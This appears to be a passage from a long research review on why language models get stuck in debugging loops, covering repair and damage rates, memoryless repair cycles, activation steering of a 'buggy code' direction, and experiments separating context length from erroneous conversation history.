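Two of the study's cases illustrate good and bad revisions. In the good one, o4-mini wrote a program to find the cheapest way to make all the numbers in a list equal, but the program checked too few candidate answers. After each failed attempt, the judging system returned a failing input with the expected and actual outputs, which gave the model specific information about what was missing. The model added more candidates each time and passed on its third attempt.

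In the failed example, DeepSeek-R1 made ten attempts at a tree problem in Java, and all ten exceeded the time limit. Its first program visited each node and, before moving on, ran a loop to undo its changes. On a tree shaped like a long chain of $n$ nodes, that loop could take up to $n$ steps at each node, so the total work grew with $n^2$. By the sixth attempt, the model had replaced the loop with a list of changes to reverse, but the list could also contain up to $n$ entries at each node, so the total work still grew with $n^2$.

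Nine of the ten programs passed the same share of tests, 99.56%. The first and sixth programs differed in text and structure but had the same flaw. The feedback may have contributed. The judge returned a failing example for a wrong answer, but for a slow program it returned only a timeout notice and an instruction to make the algorithm faster.

Extra reasoning does not always help newer models. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* allowed up to five repair passes, and the models that stalled included GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the reasoning level was raised, several models used up their token allowance before writing any code, so their results reflect the allowance more than the effect of reasoning. GPT-5.3 Codex still produced code but did not do meaningfully better.

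The problems left after five passes were probably harder on average, because the easier bugs drop out as soon as a model fixes them. The 36-fold difference between tasks in the ICML study also supports this. The paper's claim that the remaining problems were not harder, and that the models' own reasoning had become the obstacle, therefore seems unlikely.

### Models that rewrite too much

Models also tend to change too much code when debugging, the opposite of the problem in a repetition loop. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) plants small bugs in correct programs and scores models' fixes on "precision" and "recall". Precision is roughly the share of edited lines that the repair needed, with a small allowance for fixes slightly longer than the shortest one. If a model corrects the last line of the median function and adds three unnecessary lines of checks, its precision is 25%, because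 only one of the four edited lines was needed. Recall is the share of the planted bugs that the model fixed.

On 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed the tests about 76% of the time when instructed to change as little as possible. GPT-5.1-Codex had a precision of 40%, compared with 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the instructions allowed free editing, every model in the comparison became less precise, and GPT-5.1-Codex's precision fell below 20%.

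On a sample of 500 programs, the models could revise a failed answer up to three times with their earlier failures in view. They passed more tests and fixed more of the bugs, but the precision of their edits stayed the same or fell. Giving them the tests and error messages as well did not solve this. Claude Code, which had that feedback, reached a precision of only about 50%.

This result can be true even though GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the models that reproduced wrong programs for ten attempts in the ICML study. A model might rewrite code freely when it knows a solution but return the same program when it does not. The planted bugs are in otherwise correct programs, so a model that knows a standard solution can pass by writing it out again. The models in the ICML study were trying to repair their own failed solutions, and the ones that got stuck were often working on tasks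 they could not solve.

A count of exact repeats can also miss loops in which the code changes slightly each time. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) classifies the failures of tools that try to resolve reported software problems. In one category, "non-progressive iteration", the tool keeps editing the same code and produces nearly identical patches, perhaps with a renamed variable or a moved condition, while the defect remains. In a separate category, the tool abandons a failed approach for an unrelated one, which leaves partial fixes scattered through the code.

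Large edits can also introduce new bugs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* includes a manual review of failed answers that contained some correct edits. In 39% of them, the model had fixed every planted bug but broken something else. A user could easily mistake this for a loop.

Newer models do this too. On a harder set with bugs that span several lines, GPT-5.5 passed the tests 84% of the time with a precision of 61%, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76% of the time with a precision of 78%. These scores don't measure how often either model returns code that has already failed. There appears to be no published count of repeated programs for any model released since mid-2026, so the 38% and 49% figures may not describe the models programmers now use.

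## Repeated repair without memory: fixed points and cycles

Some of the benchmark loops arose when the model had no record of its earlier attempts. In September 2026, Wang-Lin and colleagues designed an experiment around that condition. They asked a model to fix any bugs in a program, then kept sending each result back in a new request with the same instructions. Only the program carried over between passes, so the model had no earlier turns to copy from.

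### Why a greedy loop never ends

Call the starting program $C_0$, and let $f$ stand for one complete pass, in which the model reads the current program and produces the next. Then

$$C_{n+1} = f(C_n).$$

With greedy decoding, the same input program always produces the same output program. Suppose the fifth pass produces the same program as the second, so that $C_5 = C_2$. The sixth pass then has the same input as the third, so $C_6 = f(C_5) = f(C_2) = C_3$. Likewise, $C_7 = C_4$ and $C_8 = C_5 = C_2$. The programs $C_2$, $C_3$ and $C_4$ then repeat forever. A single recurrence is enough to cause this because nothing in the input indicates that the model has already seen the program.

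A fixed point is a program that the model returns unchanged, so $f(C) = C$. A cycle is a set of two or more programs that the model returns in rotation, like the three above. The transient is the sequence of programs before the fixed point or cycle, here $C_0$ and $C_1$. If a model without memory changed the median function's `s[n // 2]` to `s[(n - 1) // 2]` and then changed it back, the alternating loop would be a cycle of length two.

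A greedy run must eventually start repeating. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves this for text written one token at a time, because only finitely many texts fit in a context window and the model must eventually return to one. The same argument works for programs under a length limit. It explains little about debugging, though, because there are so many possible programs that a run could go on for billions of years before it had to repeat. Experiments show that models start repeating within a practical number of passes.

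Saying that a loop lasts forever also assumes perfectly repeatable output. Thinking Machines showed that commercial services don't guarantee this, even at temperature zero. Wang-Lin and colleagues checked that outputs stayed consistent during their runs but could not promise that a rerun would match.

### What random sampling changes

Above temperature zero, $f$ gives a probability for each possible next program instead of a single program. The run becomes a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state. Returning to an old program no longer determines the next one, so the model can leave a cycle. It can still return mostly the same few programs if each is likely to be followed by another of them.

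In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase their own output 50 times. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Sampling at temperature 0.7 produced many more distinct sentences before any repeat. Individual sentences often recurred word for word, but whole paragraphs rarely did. A 40-line program is more like a paragraph than a sentence, so counting only exact repeats could miss much of the looping in sampled runs.

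More randomness does not always help. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), a paraphrasing study, found that changing the sampling settings or alternating between prompts only slightly disturbed such cycles. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked models to alter a small program 300 times in a row at temperature 1.0. One run of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite spent most of its steps alternating between two programs. The median run produced about 10 different program structures, while a conventional routine that replaced random parts of the program produced about 143.

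The number of distinct programs per run varied with the prompt and the model. Asking for "exploratory modifications" gave an average of 269, and asking for a "slightly restructured" program gave an average of 44. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on had a run with no repeats. Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and prompt only once. The programs had no bug to fix, so the results describe how models tend to rewrite code rather than a failure to debug it.

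### How the bug-fixing experiment worked

Wang-Lin and colleagues took 20 competitive programming problems and 40 C++ programs that people had submitted for each, some correct and some incorrect. The typical program was about 40 lines long. A program counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test, and each problem had an average of 23 tests.

The two models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They were told only that the program might or might not contain bugs. They received no test results and no description of the problem the program was meant to solve, so they had to guess its purpose from the code.

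The model could change the program in two ways. With whole-file rewriting, it returned the complete corrected program. With search-and-replace edits, it wrote a few sentences of reasoning, named the most important bug, quoted the faulty lines exactly and supplied new ones. Software then replaced the quoted lines, or left the program unchanged if they were not in the file.

### Repair and damage rates

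The repair rate $\alpha$ is the probability that a pass turns an incorrect program into a correct one. The damage rate $\beta$ is the probability that it turns a correct program into an incorrect one:

$$\alpha = P(C_{n+1}\text{ correct} \mid C_n\text{ incorrect}), \qquad \beta = P(C_{n+1}\text{ incorrect} \mid C_n\text{ correct}).$$

These are the rates at temperature zero.

| Model | Type of edit | Starting program | Repair rate | Damage rate |
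|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | search-and-replace | correct | 6.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini | search-and-replace | incorrect | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini | whole file | correct | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini | whole file | incorrect | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen | search-and-replace | correct | 4.1% | 42.4% |
| Qwen | search-and-replace | incorrect | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen | whole file | correct | 1.6% | 9.9% |
| Qwen | whole file | incorrect | 1.9% | 6.3% |

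Damage was more likely than repair in every row except the one where Gemini rewrote whole files that started out incorrect. That case is the closest to what happens when a user asks for a corrected program.

The rates cover every pass in a run, not just the first. In runs that began with a correct program, the model itself had broken any program that was incorrect, so Gemini's 6.2% is how often it repaired its own errors. In runs that began with an incorrect program, the damage rate is how often the model broke a program it had just fixed. Some of these figures come from few runs. Qwen's 44.0%, for example, has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

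All the rates were lower at temperature 0.7. For example, Gemini's damage rate for whole-file rewriting of correct programs fell from 16.5% to 1.5%. This is probably because the sampled runs were longer, not because randomness made the model more careful. Greedy runs stopped at the first repeated program, but sampled runs could last 100 passes, which would add many passes in which an already settled program didn't change.

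The missing problem descriptions must have caused some of the damage, but models make the same mistake even with a description. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) gave five models precise requirements and correct code, and they often judged that the code did not meet the requirements. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that asking a model to explain and fix code biases it towards assuming a defect.

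A different request can do much less harm. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, had GPT-5.1 rewrite 230 Java files five times for readability, at temperature zero and with no memory of earlier versions. For the files with usable tests, the share of tests passed fell by less than 1% with each rewrite. The request may explain only part of the difference, because GPT-5.1 is a much stronger model than the other two, and measuring the share of tests passed is less strict than requiring every test to pass.

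### A two-state illustration

Suppose that the two rates were the same for every program and never changed. If $q_n$ is the share of programs that are correct after $n$ passes, the next share is

$$q_{n+1} = (1-\beta)\,q_n + \alpha\,(1-q_n).$$

The share stops changing when repairs and damage balance, $\alpha(1-q) = \beta q$, which gives

$$q^* = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

With Gemini's rates for search-and-replace edits to correct programs, the long-run share of correct programs is $0.062/(0.062+0.293)$, or about 17%. If all the programs were correct at the start, 71% would be correct after one pass, 52% after two, 27% after five and 18% after ten. If they were all broken at the start, the share would rise to the same 17%.

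The 17% is an idealisation, not a result that Wang-Lin and colleagues report. Under greedy decoding, programs don't all have the same risk. If the model finds no bug in a correct program, it will leave it unchanged on every later pass, while another program may break at once and never recover. The figure also depends heavily on which row of the table the rates come from. The rates for incorrect starting programs give about 8% for search-and-replace edits and 58% for whole-file rewriting.

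The formula can still be useful for predicting averages. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived an equivalent one for models that see only their last answer, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They measured the rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, on tasks that included short programs. The predictions closely matched the results.

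*Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) shows that the same ratio, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is also a break-even point. When the share of correct programs is already above it, another pass is expected to lower that share. A repair loop can therefore improve a batch of mostly broken programs and worsen a batch of mostly working ones, even though the model behaves the same way in both cases.

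A model's rates can also change with the prompt. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When Reitich added material written by another model to the prompt, the first model broke 100.

### Why small edits go round in circles

Search-and-replace edits led to more and longer cycles than whole-file rewriting, and the runs took longer to settle. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model rewriting the whole file can keep its logic consistent, while a model making one edit at a time has to compensate for each change with another. They also suspect that a model often has a preferred way of writing a given program, which it can use when rewriting the file. With small edits, it has to work on somebody else's version, which can look wrong even when it isn't.

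The search-and-replace instructions also asked for written reasoning, which could have caused the cycling. Wang-Lin and colleagues tested this by having Gemini write the same kind of reasoning and then rewrite the whole file. They concluded that the small edits, not the reasoning, caused the cycles and longer runs. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the edit format from that of the instruction to fix only one bug at a time, which may matter just as much.

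Some cycles included correct code. In a cycle of length two, the model could fix the program on one pass and break it on the next, indefinitely, so whether the user got working code would depend on when the loop stopped. The model could write the correct program in these cases, but without a test it had no way to identify it as correct.

Reaching a fixed point wasn't always a good sign either. The model might have reported no bugs, but it might also have described a bug and "fixed" it with identical lines, or quoted lines that were not in the file. In the last case the program stays the same, so under greedy decoding the next pass produces the same useless edit.

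Cycling also occurs with larger edits and stronger models. When Peitek and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for general improvements to readability, it left 92% of lines unchanged by the fifth rewrite of the original files. When they asked it to focus on names, it kept renaming things in about 20% of lines, sometimes going back to earlier names. The model could not have remembered those names. Peitek and colleagues think it was switching among several similarly plausible names. This may also explain why Gemini switched between `l - k` and `l - k + 1` in the length calculation.

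### The "buggy code" direction

Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked inside Qwen for the source of this tendency to edit. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers can compare activations from two kinds of input to find a direction, which is a pattern of differences between them, and then add or subtract it while the model runs.

They first asked Qwen to answer Y or N to whether a program contained a bug. They put programs for which it gave more than 90% probability to Y in one group, $P$, and those for which it gave more than 90% to N in another, $N$. At each layer $l$, they averaged the activation $h_l$ at the last token of the prompt over each group and subtracted one average from the other:

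$$v_l = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{C\in P} h_l(C) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{C\in N} h_l(C).$$

The groups are based on Qwen's verdicts, not on whether the programs worked, so the direction represents code that Qwen classifies as buggy. By itself, it can't distinguish real bugs from false positives.

From about layer 19, this direction separated the two groups almost perfectly on programs not used to compute it. In layers 19 to 22, it was no more similar to the difference between the Y and N outputs than a random direction would be, which suggests the layers were not just preparing to write one of those letters.

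The next step was to replace the layer 22 activations $h$ with $h + \gamma v$ during bug fixing. Subtracting the direction ($\gamma = -0.5$) stopped all editing, so the correct programs stayed correct and none of the incorrect ones was fixed. Adding it ($\gamma = 0.5$) led to slightly more rounds of editing, but many runs ended early because Qwen tried to replace code that was not in the file.

In one example, with the direction added more strongly, Qwen described a working "Hello, World!" program as correct and then claimed it had a bug. With the direction subtracted, its output identified no error in a program that printed "Hello, Word!"

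The direction controls how readily Qwen edits, but turning it down did not make Qwen better at telling good code from bad. The direction may help explain the cycles, in which the model keeps finding something to change. It is less obviously relevant when a model returns identical code after a user reports a failure, and the experiment included no such reports.

### What this implies for a user with a real bug

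Gemini restored `l - k + 1` with no earlier turn to copy it from, so copying from earlier turns cannot be the only cause of repetition loops.

However, the prompt still contained the current program. Verma found that two small models solved fewer problems when they saw their own failed program than when they tried again without it, so even one faulty program may make a model less likely to succeed. The fact that loops can occur without history also doesn't mean that history is harmless.

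This experiment also differs greatly from ordinary debugging. Both models were small, and neither was given a failing test or a description of what the program should do. Many runs started from correct code, which a user would have no reason to report as broken. Even the user with the median function gave the model much more information.

Gao and colleagues show how much accurate test results can help. They gave Qwen2.5-14B working programs and allowed it to leave them unchanged. The model broke 4 of 135 programs when the test report described the current version, and 34 when the report came from an earlier, faulty version. In one case, a repair had changed a shift of 12 to the correct value of 4, and an outdated report led the model to change it back. A long debugging conversation contains many outdated reports, which could bring back old bugs in the same way, although in a conversation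 the model can at least see which report is the latest.

In another of their experiments, Qwen2.5-7B broke some correct programs when it was required to revise a second time, even though it received up-to-date test results after each revision. All the programs were broken at the start. After the first revision, 82% were correct, but after the second, only 67% were.

Stronger models working on code that really is wrong also get stuck in loops when they don't see the full history, as *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* showed with its 38% repeat rate.

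## Experiments that separate a long conversation from one full of errors

In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, models got stuck on one wrong program more often when they could see the full history of their attempts. This could have two causes. The history makes the input longer, and models often do worse with long inputs. It also fills the input with wrong programs, which the model may copy. In a real session, every failed fix adds both length and errors, so researchers can't separate the two effects from logs. They can separate them in experiments by padding a short problem with harmless text, or by changing what the earlier messages contain while keeping their length the same.

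### Padding a problem with harmless text

The popular name for the length problem comes from *Context Rot* (2025), a test of 18 models by Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications. In two of its tasks, neither involving code, models did worse with longer inputs. In the first, they answered 306 questions about a user's past chats, given either the whole chat history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with the short version, and thinking before answering raised both scores without closing the gap. But the long version also required models to search for the relevant parts, sometimes among passages that only looked relevant. The second task required no search. Models copied out a line such as "apple apple apples apple", and they became less accurate as the line grew from 25 words to 10,000.

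Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, did include code. They split each problem in two with filler in between. For the HumanEval exercises, the function's definition and description came first and the instruction to complete it came last. The filler was essays, blank space, or tokens hidden from the model, so that only the distance between the two halves changed. The models could usually still find the problem. On a multiple-choice test stretched to 30,000 tokens, the small model Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

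On code, Llama solved 57.3% of the exercises without filler. It lost 19.4 percentage points with 30,000 tokens of blank space and 50 points with 30,000 hidden tokens. Mistral-7B, another small model, lost 7.9 points with hidden tokens. The larger commercial models held up much better. With blank space, GPT-4o lost 3.1 points and Gemini 2.0 lost 1.8, although Gemini had lost 11 points at a quarter of that length, which is hard to square with a simple effect of length. (The published figures for Claude on code match its figures for an arithmetic task digit for digit, so one row is probably a copying mistake.)

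As a workaround, Du and colleagues also had the model recite the relevant text and then solve the problem from the recitation in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score on school maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) found, as Du and colleagues had, that blank space lowers scores on the multiple-choice test. In tests of finding a fact, extra length did not lower scores when the filler was ordinary neutral text. Most of the loss came from competing statements that contradicted the correct one. In a debugging conversation, a failed program is a very close competitor to the correct program.

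*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) measured how much accuracy on reasoning questions depended on where the question sat within different kinds of filler text. With neutral prose as filler, position changed the scores of three out of five models by no more than 4 points, even at 64,000 tokens, but a Qwen model's score fell by 30. Filler made of other questions with worked solutions could lower accuracy far more, by up to 94 points for the same Qwen model. When the question sat in the middle, 76% of the errors matched the answer to one of the filler questions, compared with 22% when it sat at the end. The models seem to have been taking answers from the filler. In debugging, the user's latest complaint always comes at the end, where this happened less.

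The most relevant test of newer models on code is in *Reasoning Shift* (2026), which used 1,055 programming-contest problems. The table gives each model's accuracy and average number of reasoning tokens.

| Setting | Qwen3.5-27B | Reasoning tokens | gpt-oss-120b | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 87% | 22,837 | 89% | 10,666 |
| With long irrelevant text | 85% | 17,429 | 88% | 7,173 |
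| In a multi-turn conversation | 81% | 6,222 | 83% | 6,156 |

Irrelevant text lowered these models' accuracy by only one or two points, while a conversation lowered it by six. Reasoning fell much more than accuracy did. In the conversation, Qwen did about a quarter of the reasoning it did on the problem alone. This drop could matter more in debugging, where the model has to trace a fault instead of writing something new, but the study did not test repair.

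Longer inputs often differ from shorter ones in more than length. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents succeeded every time with a short description of a system and never with a long one, because the long one omitted the exact names the task needed. Once it included them, agents did equally well with both. The same caution applies to a result that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites from a benchmark of real repository issues, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 29% with 32,000 tokens of context and 3% with 256,000. The model is old, and the additional tokens were project code, which contains many plausible places to look for a bug.

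A debugging session could plausibly reach 30,000 tokens. If each answer reprints a 200-line file at roughly ten tokens a line, ten answers take up 20,000 tokens before any explanations or error messages. The median conversation is well under 1,000 tokens, so this kind of length can't explain a loop in a conversation of that size.

### The same request in one message or several

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) kept the task fixed and changed how the user delivered it. They broke complete requests into pieces and had a language model play a user who revealed at most one piece per turn. If the task was to write a median function, the user might first ask for a function that finds the middle of a list, then mention that the list may be unsorted, and later explain what to do when it has two middle values. The conversation ended when the tested model gave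 a correct answer or the user ran out of pieces.

Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on 600 requests from six kinds of task, running each request ten times per model in each condition, for more than 200,000 conversations in all. Scores were on average 39% lower when the models received a request in pieces, one at a time, than when they received the original request whole. When all the pieces came in one message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording needed to split the requests explains little of the drop.

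The code task used short Python functions from two benchmarks. These are the scores for five of the stronger models, with the average for all 15.

| Model | Original request | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0% | 76.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 97.1% | 70.9% |
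| o3 | 86.4% | 87.2% | 53.0% |
| Average of 15 models | 72% | 66% | 51% |

The drop for code is therefore about 30%, which is smaller than the average across tasks but still very large. It doesn't require a long input. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, performance fell as soon as the request was split over two turns.

Laban and Hayashi attribute much of the trouble to models answering too early and then relying on what they had written. On code and maths, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and some requests that invite an early guess may also be harder to finish. Correct programs from these conversations were also longer, averaging 850 characters against 668 when the model had the whole request at once. This is further evidence,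 since programs would grow longer if models kept patching an early draft when they should have started again.

This gives some support to Stellman's idea that missing context causes loops. The model guesses when it lacks a requirement. It also doesn't fully drop the guess when the requirement arrives, so supplying the requirement late is worse than supplying it at the start.

In these conversations, unlike in debugging, the early programs were wrong because the user had not yet explained everything, and the user never reported a failure. A report that the code returns 3 instead of 2.5 is a much stronger reason to abandon that code.

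### Restating everything at the end

Laban and Hayashi also tested a simple fix. After sending the last piece of the request, the user restated the whole request in one more message, and the model tried again. Over four tasks, including code, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6% and GPT-4o mini's from 50.4% to 66.5%. Restating everything so far on every turn helped less, with scores of 65.3% for GPT-4o and 61.8% for GPT-4o mini.

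When the same list of pieces was sent as the only message, GPT-4o scored 90.9% and GPT-4o mini 84.4%. The latest message contained the full request whether or not a conversation came before it, so the conversation was the only difference. With the conversation, GPT-4o scored about 14 points lower and GPT-4o mini about 18 points lower, even though the models had earlier chances to answer correctly. This is strong evidence that a conversation can stop a model from solving a problem it can otherwise solve.

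It still doesn't show which part of the conversation was harmful. The history contained both the user's scattered requirements and the model's wrong answers, and either could have misled the model.

### Replacing the model's earlier answers

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, separated the effect of length from that of errors by editing only the model's side. They took finished conversations of the same kind, replaced every answer except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. All five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, still did worse when they received a request in pieces.

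Across 2,973 conversations, the replacement raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Receiving the request in pieces had lowered the models' average score by about 0.19, so removing their own answers recovered only about a seventh of that loss.

The average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required the model to call other software, but fell by 0.133 on code. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 across all tasks. On the tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

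The result for code suggests that a model's old programs are not purely harmful. One likely reason is that an early draft contains a lot of correct work, which the model loses when the draft is removed. The result may also be an artifact of the replacement text, because a chat in which the assistant has only ever replied "Acknowledged" may encourage another short reply with no program in it. Li and colleagues warn that the replacement text is unusually regular.

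They also checked whether the gain came from shortening the conversation. In 264 selected conversations, they replaced the original answer with either a single "Acknowledged" or the word repeated to match the answer's length. The short version raised scores by 0.069 and the long version by 0.068. Both gains are larger than 0.027 because this is a different mix of conversations. The benefit evidently came from removing what the model had written, not from shortening the history, at least at these lengths.

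*KnowMT-Bench* (2025) similarly found that dialogue length alone did not explain why models became less accurate on factual questions over several turns. Models did better on the last question when the history contained good answers instead of their own than when they had no history.

### Replacing one answer at a time

To find out which answers mattered, Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than it did with the full request. They replaced one earlier answer with "Acknowledged", let the model rewrite every later answer, and compared the new final score with the original. Then they restored that answer and replaced a different one. They made an average of about six replacements per conversation.

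In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one replacement improved the final score. Of the 157 conversations with a right or wrong answer, 76 went from wrong to right after a single replacement. But on average, replacements at 57.6% of the positions in a conversation made no difference, while 31.5% improved the score and 10.8% lowered it. How close the replaced answer was to the end of the conversation hardly affected the outcome, so deleting only the latest failure wouldn't reliably remove the harmful one.

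The 63.7% probably overstates how many conversations contained a damaging answer. Li and colleagues selected conversations that had gone badly, and some would have gone better on a second run with nothing changed. Output varied even at temperature zero. When they repeated 60 of the strongest replacements twice more, 43 gave the same kind of result all three times. If each run had a 10% chance of improving by luck, six independent runs would produce at least one improvement in 47% of conversations, because

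$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47.$$

The 10% is invented, but it shows how quickly the chance of "at least one" grows. Comparing the 31.5% with the 10.8% doesn't solve this either, because the conversations with right-or-wrong answers all started from a wrong answer, so a replacement could only help or make no difference.

### Histories with a chosen share of errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, controlled the number of errors directly. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and then named one word per turn. The model had to add that word's number to a running total. If $D[k_t]$ is the number for the word named on turn $t$, the correct total is

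$$S_t = S_{t-1} + D[k_t].$$

A model that repeatedly updates a running total will eventually slip even if its error rate never changes. With 99% accuracy on every turn, its chance of getting through 100 turns without a mistake is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. So a falling chance of a perfect run doesn't show that mistakes cause more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues instead measured accuracy on individual turns. They counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an early slip did not automatically make every later turn count as an error.

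They then rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When the history is all correct, any drop since the first turn comes from length. The smaller models lost accuracy this way, but the largest ones tested, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. Accuracy fell for all of these models, including the largest, as the share of wrong replies rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and that a history full of errors is most likely to continue with another error. If so, a larger model has no particular reason to be immune, since it is better at continuing whatever it is given.

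Qwen3 models with thinking switched on kept the same accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier reply was wrong. Telling other models to reason step by step did not protect them from the effect of earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues consider two possible explanations for the Qwen3 result: the models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards getting the task right, and their earlier reasoning was absent from the history. They also noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

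This seems to contradict Laban and Hayashi's finding that two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost as much performance as the other models. The tasks may account for the difference. In the running-total task, a model can ignore its old replies and add up the numbers again. In the conversations that gave the request in pieces, the reasoning models wrote answers about a third longer, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions that could mislead the model later. Debugging resembles the running total in that the model can still work from the original problem and the failing test. This fits Zhang and Kothari's finding that reasoning models kept solving problems over ten attempts with all their failed programs in view.

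Sinha and colleagues tried two other remedies. Asking the model to check its earlier total on each turn had mixed results, partly because the checks used up the context window and sometimes contained mistakes. Keeping only the most recent turns in view helped a lot, but a model can update a running total without seeing anything older than its last reply, and it can rarely debug a program that way.

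They also looked for the same pattern in records of failed agents, and judged that about 20% of failures on a general-assistance benchmark, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on a household-task benchmark resembled self-conditioning. To get these figures, they read other researchers' notes for signs that an agent had repeated its mistakes. Notes on an agent that didn't know what to do would look similar, so the experiment with edited histories is much better evidence of a cause.

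### A wrong number that stays wrong

Serval (October 2026) followed up in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* with a task that separates what a model can work out afresh from what it carries forward. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, received one record per message. Each reply had to include, among other things, the number of records seen so far and the sum of two numbers from the latest record. The model's own replies stayed in the history.

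Without added text, the model never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps. Serval then put a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before each new record. This increased the typical prompt at step 100 only from about 5,900 tokens to 6,700, but the count, which the model had to copy from its own last reply, went wrong in all 20 runs. The addition of the two numbers, which the model could do from the latest message, showed no clear change.

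In another experiment, without the irrelevant text, Serval increased the count in one of the model's replies by 10. The count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later in all 20 runs. When each later message began with a reminder of the correct count, the model corrected the error within two steps in all 20 runs. The model carried the wrong number forward partly because its instructions told it to keep counting, and the experiment can't distinguish whether it treated its last reply as correct or just continued a pattern.

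A single correction was less dependable. When Serval put the irrelevant text back and gave one reminder after the first mistake, the model returned to the right count for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, but in 4 of those 8 it later went wrong again. With a reminder before every message, the model made no errors in 20 runs. With neutral text of the same length instead, it made errors in 19 of 20. The reminder's content evidently prevented the errors, but its wording differed from the neutral text in more than the number, so the number alone may not explain the effect.

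### Weighing length against content

In most debugging conversations, the content of the history probably matters more than its length. At around 30,000 tokens, harmless text lowers the stronger models' code scores by only a few points, and matching the length of the deleted answers did not change Li and colleagues' result. Length could still be a serious problem for small models, or for agents that read hundreds of thousands of tokens of project files, where the evidence doesn't separate the effect of length from that of distracting code.

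The case that a model's past answers influence it is stronger than the case for removing them. Removing their earlier answers hurt models' performance more on code than on any other task tested. Errors can also survive outside the conversation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that Sinha and colleagues' models had only a history and no environment. An agent's broken file remains on disk after someone deletes the message that created it, and without that message the agent may have no record of why the file is broken.

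Inability cannot explain every failure in these experiments, because the same models solved the same tasks in a different context. The experiments provide much less evidence about how often a model returns the same broken program, since none of them counted repeats. The errors in the earlier turns were also drafts written before the user had finished explaining, or wrong totals that nobody complained about, and both are quite unlike a failed fix. Planting wrong code in earlier turns is closer to what happens when a user is debugging.

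## Experiments that plant wrong answers in earlier turns

*Pigeonholing* opens with a scene in which a new session produces the working fix, but the scene is an illustration, not a result. Nam and colleagues tested the idea by inserting wrong answers into the history of otherwise ordinary conversations and comparing the models' scores with their scores on the same problems without a history. They call the effect pigeonholing because the earlier answers push a model towards a narrow set of responses.

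The experiments planted errors in two ways. In the assistant version, the user poses a problem, the history shows the model giving a wrong answer, and the user poses the same problem again. The model never wrote that answer in this conversation, but its input labels the answer as its own. The exchange can be repeated, so a history of five planted turns contains the same wrong answer five times. In the user version, a single message states the problem and adds a wrong guess, introduced with "I think the correct answer is".

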